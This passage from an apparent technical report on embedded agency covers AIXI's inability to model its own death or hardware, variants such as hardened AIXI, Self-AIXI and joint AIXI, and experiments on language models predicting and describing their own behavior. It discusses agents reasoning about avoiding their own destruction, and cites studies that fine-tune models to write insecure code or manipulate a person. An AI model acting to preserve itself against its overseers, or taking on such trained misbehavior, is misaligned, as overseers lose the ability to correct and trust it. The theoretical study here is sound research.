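The most technical repair gives every environment a special symbol for death, after which it can output nothing else. Bensinger replies, as in the lamp example, that a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then outputs DEATH is longer than at least one program that reproduces the same history and continues the same way. AIXI has never seen the symbol, so it has no evidence to favor the longer program. He makes the same argument about programs that halt. Xia points out that a good predictor who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then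 zeros forever. Bensinger concedes this, but doubts that AIXI's long and messy history will look like such a series just before it jumps off a cliff.

### Which hypothesis is simpler

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called Cyan asked why a mistaken view of one's own nature should take less code than the correct one. Suppose AIXI has seen a hundred cameras go dark when crushed. One program that predicts its observations simulates the physics of the room and reads the signal on a wire from AIXI's own camera. In that program, the wire carries nothing after the anvil lands. To predict anything else, the program would need an extra rule for this one camera. Simplicity might therefore favor predicting a blank signal, and Bensinger's claim that AIXI could never strongly expect its experience to end looks too strong. He allowed in the comments that if AIXI did form a conception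 of death, his criticism would be "very wrong".

However, an AIXI that expects a dark camera and no reward still plans to choose the best action at every step while the camera is dark. It has learned something about its vulnerability, but it still doesn't know that its ability to choose depends on its hardware.

Another reader, itaibn0, imagined one AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data, much like sites A and B. Each time someone destroys a machine, AIXI finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. It seems that AIXI could extrapolate to the loss of the last machine and try to avoid it. But after every loss it has observed, the surviving machines went on computing its choices, so all its data also fit the belief that each machine only provides sensors and actuators for a mind located somewhere else.

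### Souls and pain

According to people who have discussed the problem with him, Hutter doesn't expect it to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch itself act, just as a person writing a note can see the hand, the pen and the words. The agent would use these observations to build a model of its body that covers most of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces the actions. Hutter also points out that for much of history people believed their souls were separate from their bodies, and that this did them little practical harm.

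Critics reply that pain protected these people, whatever they believed about souls. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. They may jump off a roof to impress their friends, or keep walking on a damaged foot until it becomes infected and they lose the leg. If humans need pain to avoid such injuries, the survival of human dualists doesn't show that a dualist can stay safe by reasoning alone.

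Engineers could give AIXI something like pain by connecting sensors in its body to its reward. It would learn to avoid whatever triggered them long before it understood what the signals meant. This improves on Xia's punishment because the damage itself triggers the signal, so no one has to press a button. However, AIXI still can't learn from experience about an event that destroys the machine the first time it happens.

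Hutter's reply is persuasive as a point about behavior. People who believed in souls knew a great deal about what could kill them, partly because they had watched others die and took themselves to be similar. But they didn't have an accurate view of how their bodies produced their choices. They are good evidence that an agent can know it is vulnerable and roughly locate itself in the world while being wrong about its dependence on its body.

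### Death as missing probability

AIXI can already expect its percepts to end, without a special symbol. The probabilities that an environment gives to the next percept may add up to less than 1. This is because some programs stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all and remove them. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e|h,a)$$

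If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again, since its policy takes as input only histories that end in a percept. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves just as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. Action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps count for ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, because the agent has to survive to collect each reward. An agent that knows these rules plays it safe. (If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values become −2 and −⅓, and the agent prefers the dangerous action. In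 a world without death, the subtraction would change nothing.)

The example doesn't mention a computer. Martin and colleagues observe that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Bensinger described programs that halt as predictions that everything might end, including AIXI, rather than predictions that the world will go on without AIXI. An anvil falling on the processor would give AIXI the same shortfall as the end of the universe.

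Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of dying. A program may also stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, in which case the shortfall only means that it makes no prediction about what comes next. They model this alternative with imprecise probability, in which the missing probability could belong to any continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, a standard rule from that theory gives each policy the same value as the usual formula for discounted rewards, so we couldn't tell from AIXI's choices whether it expected to die or had no idea what would happen.

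### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI's estimate of its own risk is also systematically wrong. Suppose each job it runs has a 10% chance of permanently destroying its only machine. Let μ be this environment, and let μ_norm be the same environment with that 10% redistributed among the percepts, so that the percepts never stop. Each time AIXI survives a job, the odds of μ against μ_norm are multiplied by 0.9. After 50 jobs they have fallen by a factor of nearly 200. Only AIXI's death could raise them, and AIXI never observes its death.

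Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate of the probability of death goes to zero, whatever the true risk. Watching other machines fail only delays this. If a program in which AIXI's own machine is the sole exception is 30 bits longer than one that treats all machines alike, about 200 survivals are enough to make up for it. (A person who had survived 200 such rounds might reasonably suspect the same thing.)

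The result covers only the actions AIXI takes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives another example, in which one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that always takes the safe action gets no evidence about the cliff, so it keeps whatever belief it had that jumping is fatal. It can become confident that it will live forever without concluding that no action could kill it.

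### When the body performs a different action

In the examples so far, AIXI has always carried out the actions it chose. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which it wouldn't. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its decisions instead of predicting them. Wyeth considers this a better test than Soares's box that destroys its prizes when it detects heat. A version of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs would learn that some of them produce heat, as it learns any other effect of its actions.

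AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history it could have produced, but not after "off-policy" histories, which contain actions it would never have chosen. The simplest way to extend the definition to these cases is to accept the recorded actions and choose the best next action. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has played badly. You learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes. After an hour in the radioactive room, AIXI would treat its own blunders the same way and learn nothing about radiation from them.

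### Recomputing the actions

Wyeth and Hutter devised another extension, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. It ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have done. It begins with the first action that AIXI would choose, then finds the action AIXI would choose after that one and the first percept, and continues up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

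The agent then chooses $a^*_t$, regardless of what its body has been doing. It needs only a memory of its percepts.

Let f be the corruption function. It gives the probability $f(a'_i|a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$ that the body performs action $a'_i$ when the agent chooses $a_i$, and it can depend on everything that the body has done and received before. The true environment μ responds to what the body does. Seen from the side of the agent's choices, however, the corruption and the environment together look like a single environment:

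$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i|a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

(The double bar means "when the actions are".) If f is computable, then μ_f is one of the environments that AIXI already considers.

Wyeth proves that hardened AIXI acting in μ, with f corrupting its actions, receives any given series of percepts with exactly the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting without corruption in μ_f:

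$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t})=\mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}e_{1:t})$$

Here π_off is the policy of hardened AIXI, and f∘π_off is what its body does. Whatever the body has done, the agent's choice at step i is $a^*_i$, so the body performs $a'_i$ with probability $f(a'_i|a'_{<i},a^*_i,e_{<i})$. Multiplying these probabilities by μ and summing over all the actions the body might have performed gives the definition of μ_f with $a^*$ as the actions. Since percepts include rewards, the expected reward is also the same.

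So for this agent, tampering with its processor is no harder to deal with than an odd rule in a game. If f always swaps left and right, the agent can learn to choose left when it wants to go right. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn this quickly, or at all, only that it will do as well as ordinary AIXI would in μ_f, which may contain traps.

### Learning from a magnet

The agent also needs to see what its body does, for example through a camera or in a mirror. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near its processor on 40 occasions when it chooses to raise its arm, and the arm drops on 20 of them. On 400 other occasions, without the magnet, the arm always rises. If the arm fails at random, at a rate of 20 in 440, the observed pattern has a probability of about $2^{-117}$. If it fails half the time when the magnet is near and never otherwise, the probability is $2^{-40}$. The magnet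 hypothesis gets more weight unless its program is at least 77 bits longer.

With the simplest extension, AIXI has no such evidence. Its record for those 20 occasions lists "drop" as the action, and the camera shows the arm dropping, so there is no mismatch to explain.

A program that contains the physics of the laboratory needs little extra code to describe the effect of the magnet, because it can apply the same physics to the processor. That physics also implies that a crushed processor would never again carry out the chosen actions, which could mean no reward forever. Hardened AIXI should then avoid the anvil without having to try it. Wyeth's argument for this is informal and requires the machine to run a very good approximation of AIXI. It also requires the engineers to teach the agent about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with the agent before they give it powerful limbs.

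The physics of the processor determines what the robot does at all times, not only when a magnet is nearby, so AIXI might come to believe that its choices never have any effect and that it is only watching a machine. Wyeth answers that the physics predicts the robot's actions poorly while nobody is interfering. No environment that AIXI considers contains an exact copy of AIXI, whereas $a^*$ matches the robot's actions every time. The hypothesis that AIXI's choices control the robot therefore gains weight exactly when they do.

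### What hardened AIXI knows about its machine

Any version of AIXI can learn general facts about computers. The tampering also lets the agent learn how it is vulnerable, because it learns which events disturb its actions and can extrapolate to events that would disturb them permanently.

Interference also lets the agent locate itself in a practical sense. If a magnet at site A makes the arm drop and a magnet at site B doesn't, the agent can infer that the relevant machine is at A. But it would represent that machine as one that can come between its choices and their effects, not as the one that makes the choices. A bridge hypothesis could express that the machine makes the choices. The agent also needs the interference to find the machine at all. Wyeth suspects that merely observing that computers exist might never lead the agent to consider itself part of the universe.

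With dependence, it gets only as far as its conduct. If f varies with the physical state x, we can write the policy that an outsider observes as

$$\pi_x(a'|h)=\sum_a f(a'|a,x)\,\pi(a|h)$$

Hardened AIXI can learn f, and so how the robot's behavior changes with x. But it attributes the whole change to something that happens after it has chosen. Wyeth says the agent can't literally believe that its choices depend on its brain. The theorem similarly assumes that the agent's memory of its percepts and its calculation of $a^*$ always work. In a real robot, the same radiation could damage both.

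The missing part matters most for upgrades. A person who understands that thinking depends on the brain can expect a better brain to make better choices. Hardened AIXI already assumes its choices are the best possible, so it has no reason to expect a faster processor to help, except by carrying out those choices more reliably. Real hardware could run only an approximation of AIXI, which would improve with more computing power. Wyeth suggests that such an approximation might regard its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, but he has not been able to prove this. An agent that predicts its own future choices, such as Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, doesn't have to assume that they will be the best ones.

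## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that records what it sees and does can try to predict both, and a model of its own conduct improves its predictions. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example receives 1,000 requests for forged prescriptions and declines 980 of them. A predictor with no model of the assistant's behavior gives "declines" and "complies" a probability of ½ each, so its penalty is 1 bit per request, or 1,000 bits in total. The total falls to about 159 bits if the predictor gives "declines" a probability of 0.95, and to about 141 bits if it uses the true rate of 0.98.

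This saving comes entirely from the behavioral self-model q(a|h). A fact about the chips could reduce the remaining 141 bits only if it helped predict which 20 requests the assistant would grant.

### Whether a predictor recognizes itself

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, discussed an imaginary AI that answers any question about the future. He expected it to treat data about itself like any other data, even if its world model included a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions. He suspected that treating this machine as special, which he called having an "ego", would require special code.

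The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments, arguing that machine learning favors simple functions. If the training data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, a separate self-model would duplicate information already in the machinery that makes its predictions. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, so we should expect training to produce this sharing, which Hubinger considers to be the ego.

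Maxwell answered that training data are rarely about the learner. People don't learn how brains work just by having one, and he thought the predictor would be in the position of an aspiring neuroscientist. Hubinger replied that people have very good models of themselves despite having poor models of brains, and that they can connect those self-models to their actions. In this report's terms, a good behavioral self-model doesn't require substrate knowledge.

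Maxwell then compared Hubinger's argument to expecting zip, the file compressor, to shrink its own source code to a few bytes because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that training favors a short description of the network, not of the data. In GPT-2, an early language model, the trained weights contain everything about how the model makes its predictions, so a second copy in its world model would be wasteful. This is a good reply about the network's outputs, since a trained network can predict its own answer by computing it, whereas zip is a fixed program that doesn't change to fit the files it compresses. But computing an answer doesn't reveal the weights that produced it. Maxwell argued that if some of a network's weights were hidden, the network would do terribly at predicting them from the others in the same layer, because nobody trained it for that task. Hubinger accepted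 this, but said that the network would still understand its predictive process and therefore its output.

A predictor could also use its own machinery to predict "the Predict-O-Matic" without identifying that machine as itself. In the same way, someone who sees a stapler can assume that it works like other staplers without concluding that it is the one that was on another desk yesterday. Hubinger was not persuaded, and still expected the pressure toward simplicity to produce models that aren't dualist.

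Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that a predictor can easily model its own outputs once its data require it to. Maxwell's examples show that this ability does not make it any easier for the predictor to learn facts about its weights or chips.

 

Maxwell's premise about training data also describes current practice less well than it described practice in 2019. As Meulemans and colleagues note, developers now use reinforcement learning to let agents generate their own experience, so the data increasingly include the agents' own outputs.

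### Predictions that change the outcome

Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that the result depends on the predictor's training. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of situations and outcomes would probably stay dualist, because its answers can't affect those outcomes. But if the predictor answers first and is then scored against what happens, it will score better if it takes the effects of its own answers into account. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind.

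Self-fulfilling predictions don't prove that a predictor has a self-model. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, A and B, where A happens 99% of the time if the predictor announces A, and B always happens if it announces B. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect and that B has the same probability in every round. It estimates this probability and announces B with that probability. If it announces B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so its estimate rises and it announces B more often. Eventually it announces B every time and is always right, even though it has no model of itself.

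### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that its future actions will be the best ones. Self-AIXI, the agent that Catt and colleagues defined, predicts them instead. It considers many policies that it might be following, just as AIXI considers many environments:

$$\zeta(a|h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi|h)\,\pi(a|h)$$

The weight ω(π|h) of a policy grows when that policy gave a high probability to the actions the agent took. To choose its next action, Self-AIXI optimizes only one step:

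$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here Q is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the behavior ζ predicted. The choice then becomes part of the record, so ζ learns to predict these small improvements too. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

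Self-prediction could help the robot that cleans up radioactive rooms. Suppose it earns 1 per step outside the rooms. Inside, the right action earns 3, but radiation spoils four out of five actions, and a spoiled action earns nothing. AIXI expects 3 per step inside. If Self-AIXI's record includes the spoiled actions, ζ learns to predict them, so the agent expects only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per step inside and stays outside. Catt and colleagues don't discuss damaged hardware, but this result follows from their formula if one of the policies under consideration is erratic whenever the radiation reading is high.

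The robot's self-model is still behavioral. The radiation reading is part of the history h, and ζ predicts how the robot acts after different readings. The robot doesn't need to represent a processor or know that radiation flips bits in one.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies it considers. Another, which they call being "sensible off-policy", limits how badly the agent's conduct can turn out after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjectured that this condition fails only in exotic cases. Wyeth indicated that Self-AIXI can fail to converge, and Meulemans and colleagues proved it for a prior that favors simple hypotheses, as AIXI's does. Their proof uses an agent with "dogmatic beliefs" that departing from its usual conduct would lead to disaster. The agent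 never departs from that conduct and so never finds out that it was wrong, which means it can act badly even while predicting its own actions almost perfectly.

Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter give a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ the joint starting weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$. This makes the two independent, so Self-AIXI learns nothing about its environment from learning which policy it follows.

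### Joint AIXI

Hutter had already suggested in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that one could treat the agent's actions as random variables, like its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyze an agent of this kind, joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses $\nu_i$ gives a probability to the whole record, actions included. When the agent considers action a after history h, the hypothesis has the weight

$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

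An agent that predicts its own actions can use them as evidence about the world. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that its room is too hot. It makes arithmetic mistakes half the time in a hot room and 1% of the time in a cool one. After one mistake, the probability that the room is hot rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. AIXI can't make this inference from its own mistake, but joint AIXI can.

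However, joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For at least one infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards goes to zero. AIXI's own predictor doesn't have this problem, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies the action, and that hypothesis predicts every reward correctly regardless of how the agent chooses.

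No algorithm can generate the troublesome sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider such sequences because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that produces its actions is not among those hypotheses. They treat the actions as though an adversary had picked them, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever act this way.

Normalizing the predictor's probabilities solves part of the problem. The probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, so we divide each by their sum. For example, 0.6 for "1" and 0.2 for "0" become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

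Normalization removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death, so a normalized agent would need some other way to represent its own death.

### Universes that contain the agent's policy

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single set of hypotheses for actions and percepts, and call each hypothesis a universe, λ. The weighted average of these universes, ρ, gives both a self-model ρ(a|h) and an environment model ρ(e|h,a). They call the resulting theory embedded universal predictive intelligence.

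These agents can use what they know about themselves to predict others. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice can have reason to cooperate, because it expects its copy to cooperate if it does. The agent needs to know that the other behaves similarly, but not what physical substrate either runs on.

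The predictions will become accurate if ρ gives some weight to the true universe, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call the grain-of-truth property. It is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, which bases its choices on ρ. Adding the agent's policy to the hypotheses changes ρ, which can change the policy, so the agent may no longer follow the policy we added. Maxwell described an informal version of this problem as a hall of mirrors, in which the Predict-O-Matic has to simulate itself simulating itself. He thought a practical system might avoid this by using a low-resolution model of itself.

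A reflective oracle solves the problem exactly. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than q?", even if T consults the same device. When the probability equals q, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would do the opposite. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

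With such an oracle, the agent can be one of the programs it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore see no reason to treat the actions of a reflective version of AIXI as adversarial. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, and compares the agent's uncertainty about its own strategy to that of people, who plan without knowing which strategy they will follow. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs it predicts can use.

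These constructions show that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle. An algorithm can approximate a suitable reflective oracle with increasing accuracy, but the agents that Meulemans and colleagues define are incomputable. Any practical version will probably lack the grain-of-truth property. All the agents must also share the same oracle, which makes their predictions of one another consistent in advance.

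### Embedded without hardware

In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, a universe is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and percepts. In an appendix, they describe one way to embed an agent in an environment, which is to fix its policy so that the other agents face an environment that includes its behavior. A policy in this sense has no location, temperature or power supply, so calling these agents "embedded" does not imply that they know about their machines.

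Their discussion of free will refers to "physical possibility", but they use the term to mean what can happen under the true universe's laws, and they say their account doesn't rely on grouping physical states. They leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm, and set aside changes that the environment makes to the agent's policy.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Anything that overwrites those bits changes the agent, so the agent's dependence on its substrate is part of the model. Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

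The universes of Meulemans and colleagues can also include hardware. One of the programs that generate them could simulate a data center in detail and read the agent's actions from a simulated chip. How much this possibility matters depends on how much weight such a program would get.

### The cost of adding a machine

Suppose hypothesis 1 is "my actions follow rule R" and hypothesis 2 is "a machine at site A computes R, and its outputs are my actions". If hypothesis 2 takes k more bits to describe, it starts with $2^{-k}$ times the weight of hypothesis 1. Both give the same probabilities to everything in the record, so Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged however long the record becomes. With k = 20, the ratio is about one millionth.

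If the two hypotheses also agree about every possible future, the difference has no effect on prediction. Meulemans and colleagues treat programs that produce the same probabilities as one universe and add up their weights. But if a fire is about to destroy site A, hypothesis 2 implies that the replies will stop, while hypothesis 1 implies that they will continue. If these are the only hypotheses, an agent certain about the fire still assigns a probability of only about one in a million to its replies stopping.

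The extra length k can also be negative. Suppose the agent's percepts include detailed logs of the machine at site A, and the shortest explanation of those logs already contains R, which takes 5,000 bits to describe. If hypothesis 1 describes R again to explain the agent's actions, that adds another 5,000 bits. Hypothesis 2 only has to point to the machine, which might take 30 bits, so it is 4,970 bits shorter and gets almost all the weight. This is Hubinger's argument about duplication, but it works only because the data are about the machine, which is the condition Maxwell insisted on.

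Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of saving. If K(π) is the length of the shortest description of the policy, K(ν) that of the environment and K(λ) that of both together, then the saving is roughly

$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

They prove that a prior based on program length always favors some combinations of policy and environment in this way, and that the saving in length has no upper limit. Self-AIXI can't benefit from this because it weights the policy and the environment independently, so the full length of each counts.

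A shorter description still doesn't identify which machine the agent is. If sites A and B both run R, a program can save as many bits by pointing to either one. It could also represent R as a rule that the agent shares with both machines, as the twins share a policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Simple physics as the shortest hypothesis

The strongest objection to this comparison is that a hypothesis might not need to describe R. If simple laws and a simple starting state produced the whole universe, they also produced the engineers, the training data, the machine at site A and its rule. A program could simulate the universe from those laws and that starting state, then read the agent's history from the right place in the simulation. This program might be the shortest hypothesis, and it would include the hardware.

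*AIXI and Existential Despair*, an essay on the forum Less Wrong, describes an agent in an indestructible box, with one wire for its inputs and another for its outputs. Given a description of the universe, another 10,000 bits are enough to specify the signals on both wires. In one model, the agent's outputs determine the signal on the output wire. In a second model, physics alone determines everything, including that signal. Both models predict perfectly, but the second is about 10,000 bits shorter.

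A comment on the essay points out that AIXI's complexity penalty doesn't count the bits needed to specify actions, so the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be corrupted or that use Solomonoff's method directly. Joint AIXI is the second kind of agent. Its hypotheses must account for actions as well as percepts, so using physics could shorten them by the full length of R. For a language model, whose policy depends on billions of learned numbers, that length could be far more than 10,000 bits.

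If the laws are random, the saving is smaller, because the physics hypothesis gives a low probability to the particular accidents that shaped the weights. Each fair coin toss that affected the weights adds one bit to the physics-based description. But describing R directly would also require bits for those accidents' effects on R, so the physics-based description could still be shorter.

For an ideal learner in a universe with simple laws, the objection seems largely right. Its best hypothesis would contain the machine, identify the machine's outputs as the learner's actions, and predict how a fire would affect those outputs. The learner would then have all four parts of substrate knowledge, at least implicitly. It might still be unsure of its exact location if several machines fit its history equally well.

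An ideal learner would still have some doubt about unusual events. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* points out that an event can be simple from the learner's point of view but complicated in physical terms, such as every pixel of its camera turning black. A program could follow ordinary physics until that happens and then do something else. If the exception takes 10 extra bits, the program keeps about a thousandth of the weight the learner gives to ordinary physics until the learner sees a black image. The learner might therefore remain less certain about the consequences of its own destruction than its knowledge of physics seems to justify.

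A more serious problem arises when the agent has to choose. Suppose the physics hypothesis has all but a millionth of the weight and implies that the agent will certainly stay in the room. To evaluate leaving, joint AIXI conditions on an action that this hypothesis rules out, so the expected reward for leaving depends entirely on the hypotheses that share the remaining millionth. In the essay's version, the physics-only model gives the same result for every output, so strange models such as "a certain string of bits brings a huge reward" can determine what the agent does. One commenter replied that each such model has an opposite in which the string brings a loss, so they should cancel. The essay answers that they are very unlikely to cancel exactly. An agent could therefore know how its machine works and still have poor beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently.

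### Learners that cannot simulate the physics

A real learner can't simulate the entire world that contains it, so it usually can't work out what the physics-only model implies for its next output. *AIXI and Existential Despair* considers how this could change the comparison. Suppose the learner can check the physics-only model against 1% of the signals on its output wire and treats the rest as coin tosses. It can check the other model, in which its own outputs determine the signals, against all of them. The physics-only model then loses 0.99 bits per signal relative to this other model, so its advantage of 10,000 bits disappears after about 10,100 signals.

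The essay doubts that a sensible learner would reason this way. The learner could give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that the physics-only model gets every unchecked signal right, instead of treating each signal as a separate coincidence. Similarly, many people believe that the laws of physics produce their behavior, even though nobody can simulate their own brain from those laws.

This shows that a bounded learner can accept dependence as a general fact, but not that the fact helps it predict its next action. People usually predict what they will order for lunch by considering their habits, not physics. A language model needs R in its weights to produce its replies at all, so it can't leave R out even if it knows that chips compute R. The physics objection is therefore much weaker for a bounded learner, because the learner can't use the large saving in description length.

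Hypothesis 2 may still need only a slightly longer description than hypothesis 1, because a model that has learned about data centers from text already has most of the concepts it needs. If connecting them to its own outputs takes only 5 more bits, hypothesis 2 starts with 1/32 of the weight of hypothesis 1. If the model's record then shows a gap in its replies during a power cut at site A, and that gap had a probability of ½ under hypothesis 2 and 1/1,000 under hypothesis 1, the odds become about 16 to 1 in favor of hypothesis 2.

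Direct observation of the hardware can have a similar effect. According to the essay, if a learner sees even one physical cause of its output before the output itself, a separate rule for the output adds little. For example, a log might show the number in a chip's memory just before it is sent over the wire. An assistant that sees only the text of a conversation has no such log.

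## What experiments show language models know about themselves

If Hubinger was right that a network can predict its own answers by reusing the mechanisms that produce them, a language model should predict its own answers better than other models can. Researchers have tested this since 2024, and have also tested whether models notice changes in their internal states and whether they can explain how they reach an answer. Most of these experiments concern the behavioral self-model or introspection, but a few come close to examining how a model's output depends on the state of the system that runs it.

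### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) began by asking language models short questions, such as how to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". Suppose a model M1 answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the question and ask M1 what the second character of its response would be. The right answer is "o", and M1 has to give it without first writing "Togo" or any reasoning. The researchers also asked M1 whether it would name an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

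Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model, M1, on 30,000 questions about its own answers. They then fine-tuned a different model, M2, on equally many questions about M1's answers, and tested both on tasks that neither had practiced. If the examples were M1's only source of information about itself, M2 should have done equally well, but M1 did better in every pair of models tested. When M1 was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and M2 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, M1 was ahead by 17 percentage points.

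The predictions were still not very good after this training. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behavior rose from 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, to 49.4%. Models struggled to predict the third word of their output, or anything that depended on a long answer such as a story. The training also didn't make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

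In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned M1 again so that it answered some kinds of question differently, without giving it any new examples about itself. This changed its answers to other questions too, and its predictions of its own behavior followed the change. If M1 had memorized a fixed self-description in the first round of training, its predictions would still have matched the old behavior.

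One proposed explanation is self-simulation: M1 works out its answer internally and then identifies the second character of that answer. If this is right, M1 hardly needs a stored self-model, because running the system gives π_x(a|h) for whatever physical state x it is in. M1 could therefore predict its answers correctly after someone had changed its weights, without knowing about the change. But M1 can't find out how it would answer in another state, such as with a failing chip, by running itself as it is. For that, it would have to represent x and consider a different value. Self-simulation can therefore provide a good behavioral self-model without any knowledge of M1's dependence on its physical state.

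(Binder and colleagues point out that M2's failure doesn't prove that no model could derive these facts from the data. M2 saw many examples of M1's behavior, but it didn't see everything M1 had learned from.)

### Models without practice

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave 15 models three tests of self-prediction without fine-tuning, and most of them did poorly. In the first test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it had to pick out which of several words it had probably listed. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 63% of the words. In the second test, models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some for dangerous information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 32% of the time.

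The third test asked models to rank four exam questions by how hard they would find them. A question the model got wrong counted as harder than one it got right. When correctness didn't separate two questions, the one that took the model more text to answer counted as harder. Larger models put about 70% of question pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better (68.3%) than their counterparts that don't (68.7%).

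Ezra and colleagues take 50% as the score for guessing. They suspect a fundamental limitation, since a language model can't run itself and look at the result, and so can only estimate it. This conclusion seems too strong. Binder's models also did about as well as a simple guess before their training, so the models in the benchmark may not have learned to use what they could compute.

Some of the scores also reflect more than self-knowledge. In the association test, most of the words the models were asked about weren't in their lists, so a model that always said no would have scored above 50%. The models mostly went wrong by saying yes too often. In the refusal test, nearly all the models erred mainly by predicting that they would refuse requests that they then answered. The models also judged for themselves whether their responses had answered the request, and a reply in the wrong format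 counted as an error. The benchmark is good evidence that accurate self-prediction doesn't come automatically with general ability, but it only weakly suggests that models can't learn it.

### Describing a habit

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain reward. The models could then describe this behavior, although nobody had trained them to do so.

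In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this effect. They studied three behaviors from Betley and colleagues' work: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model must get a person to say a certain word without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

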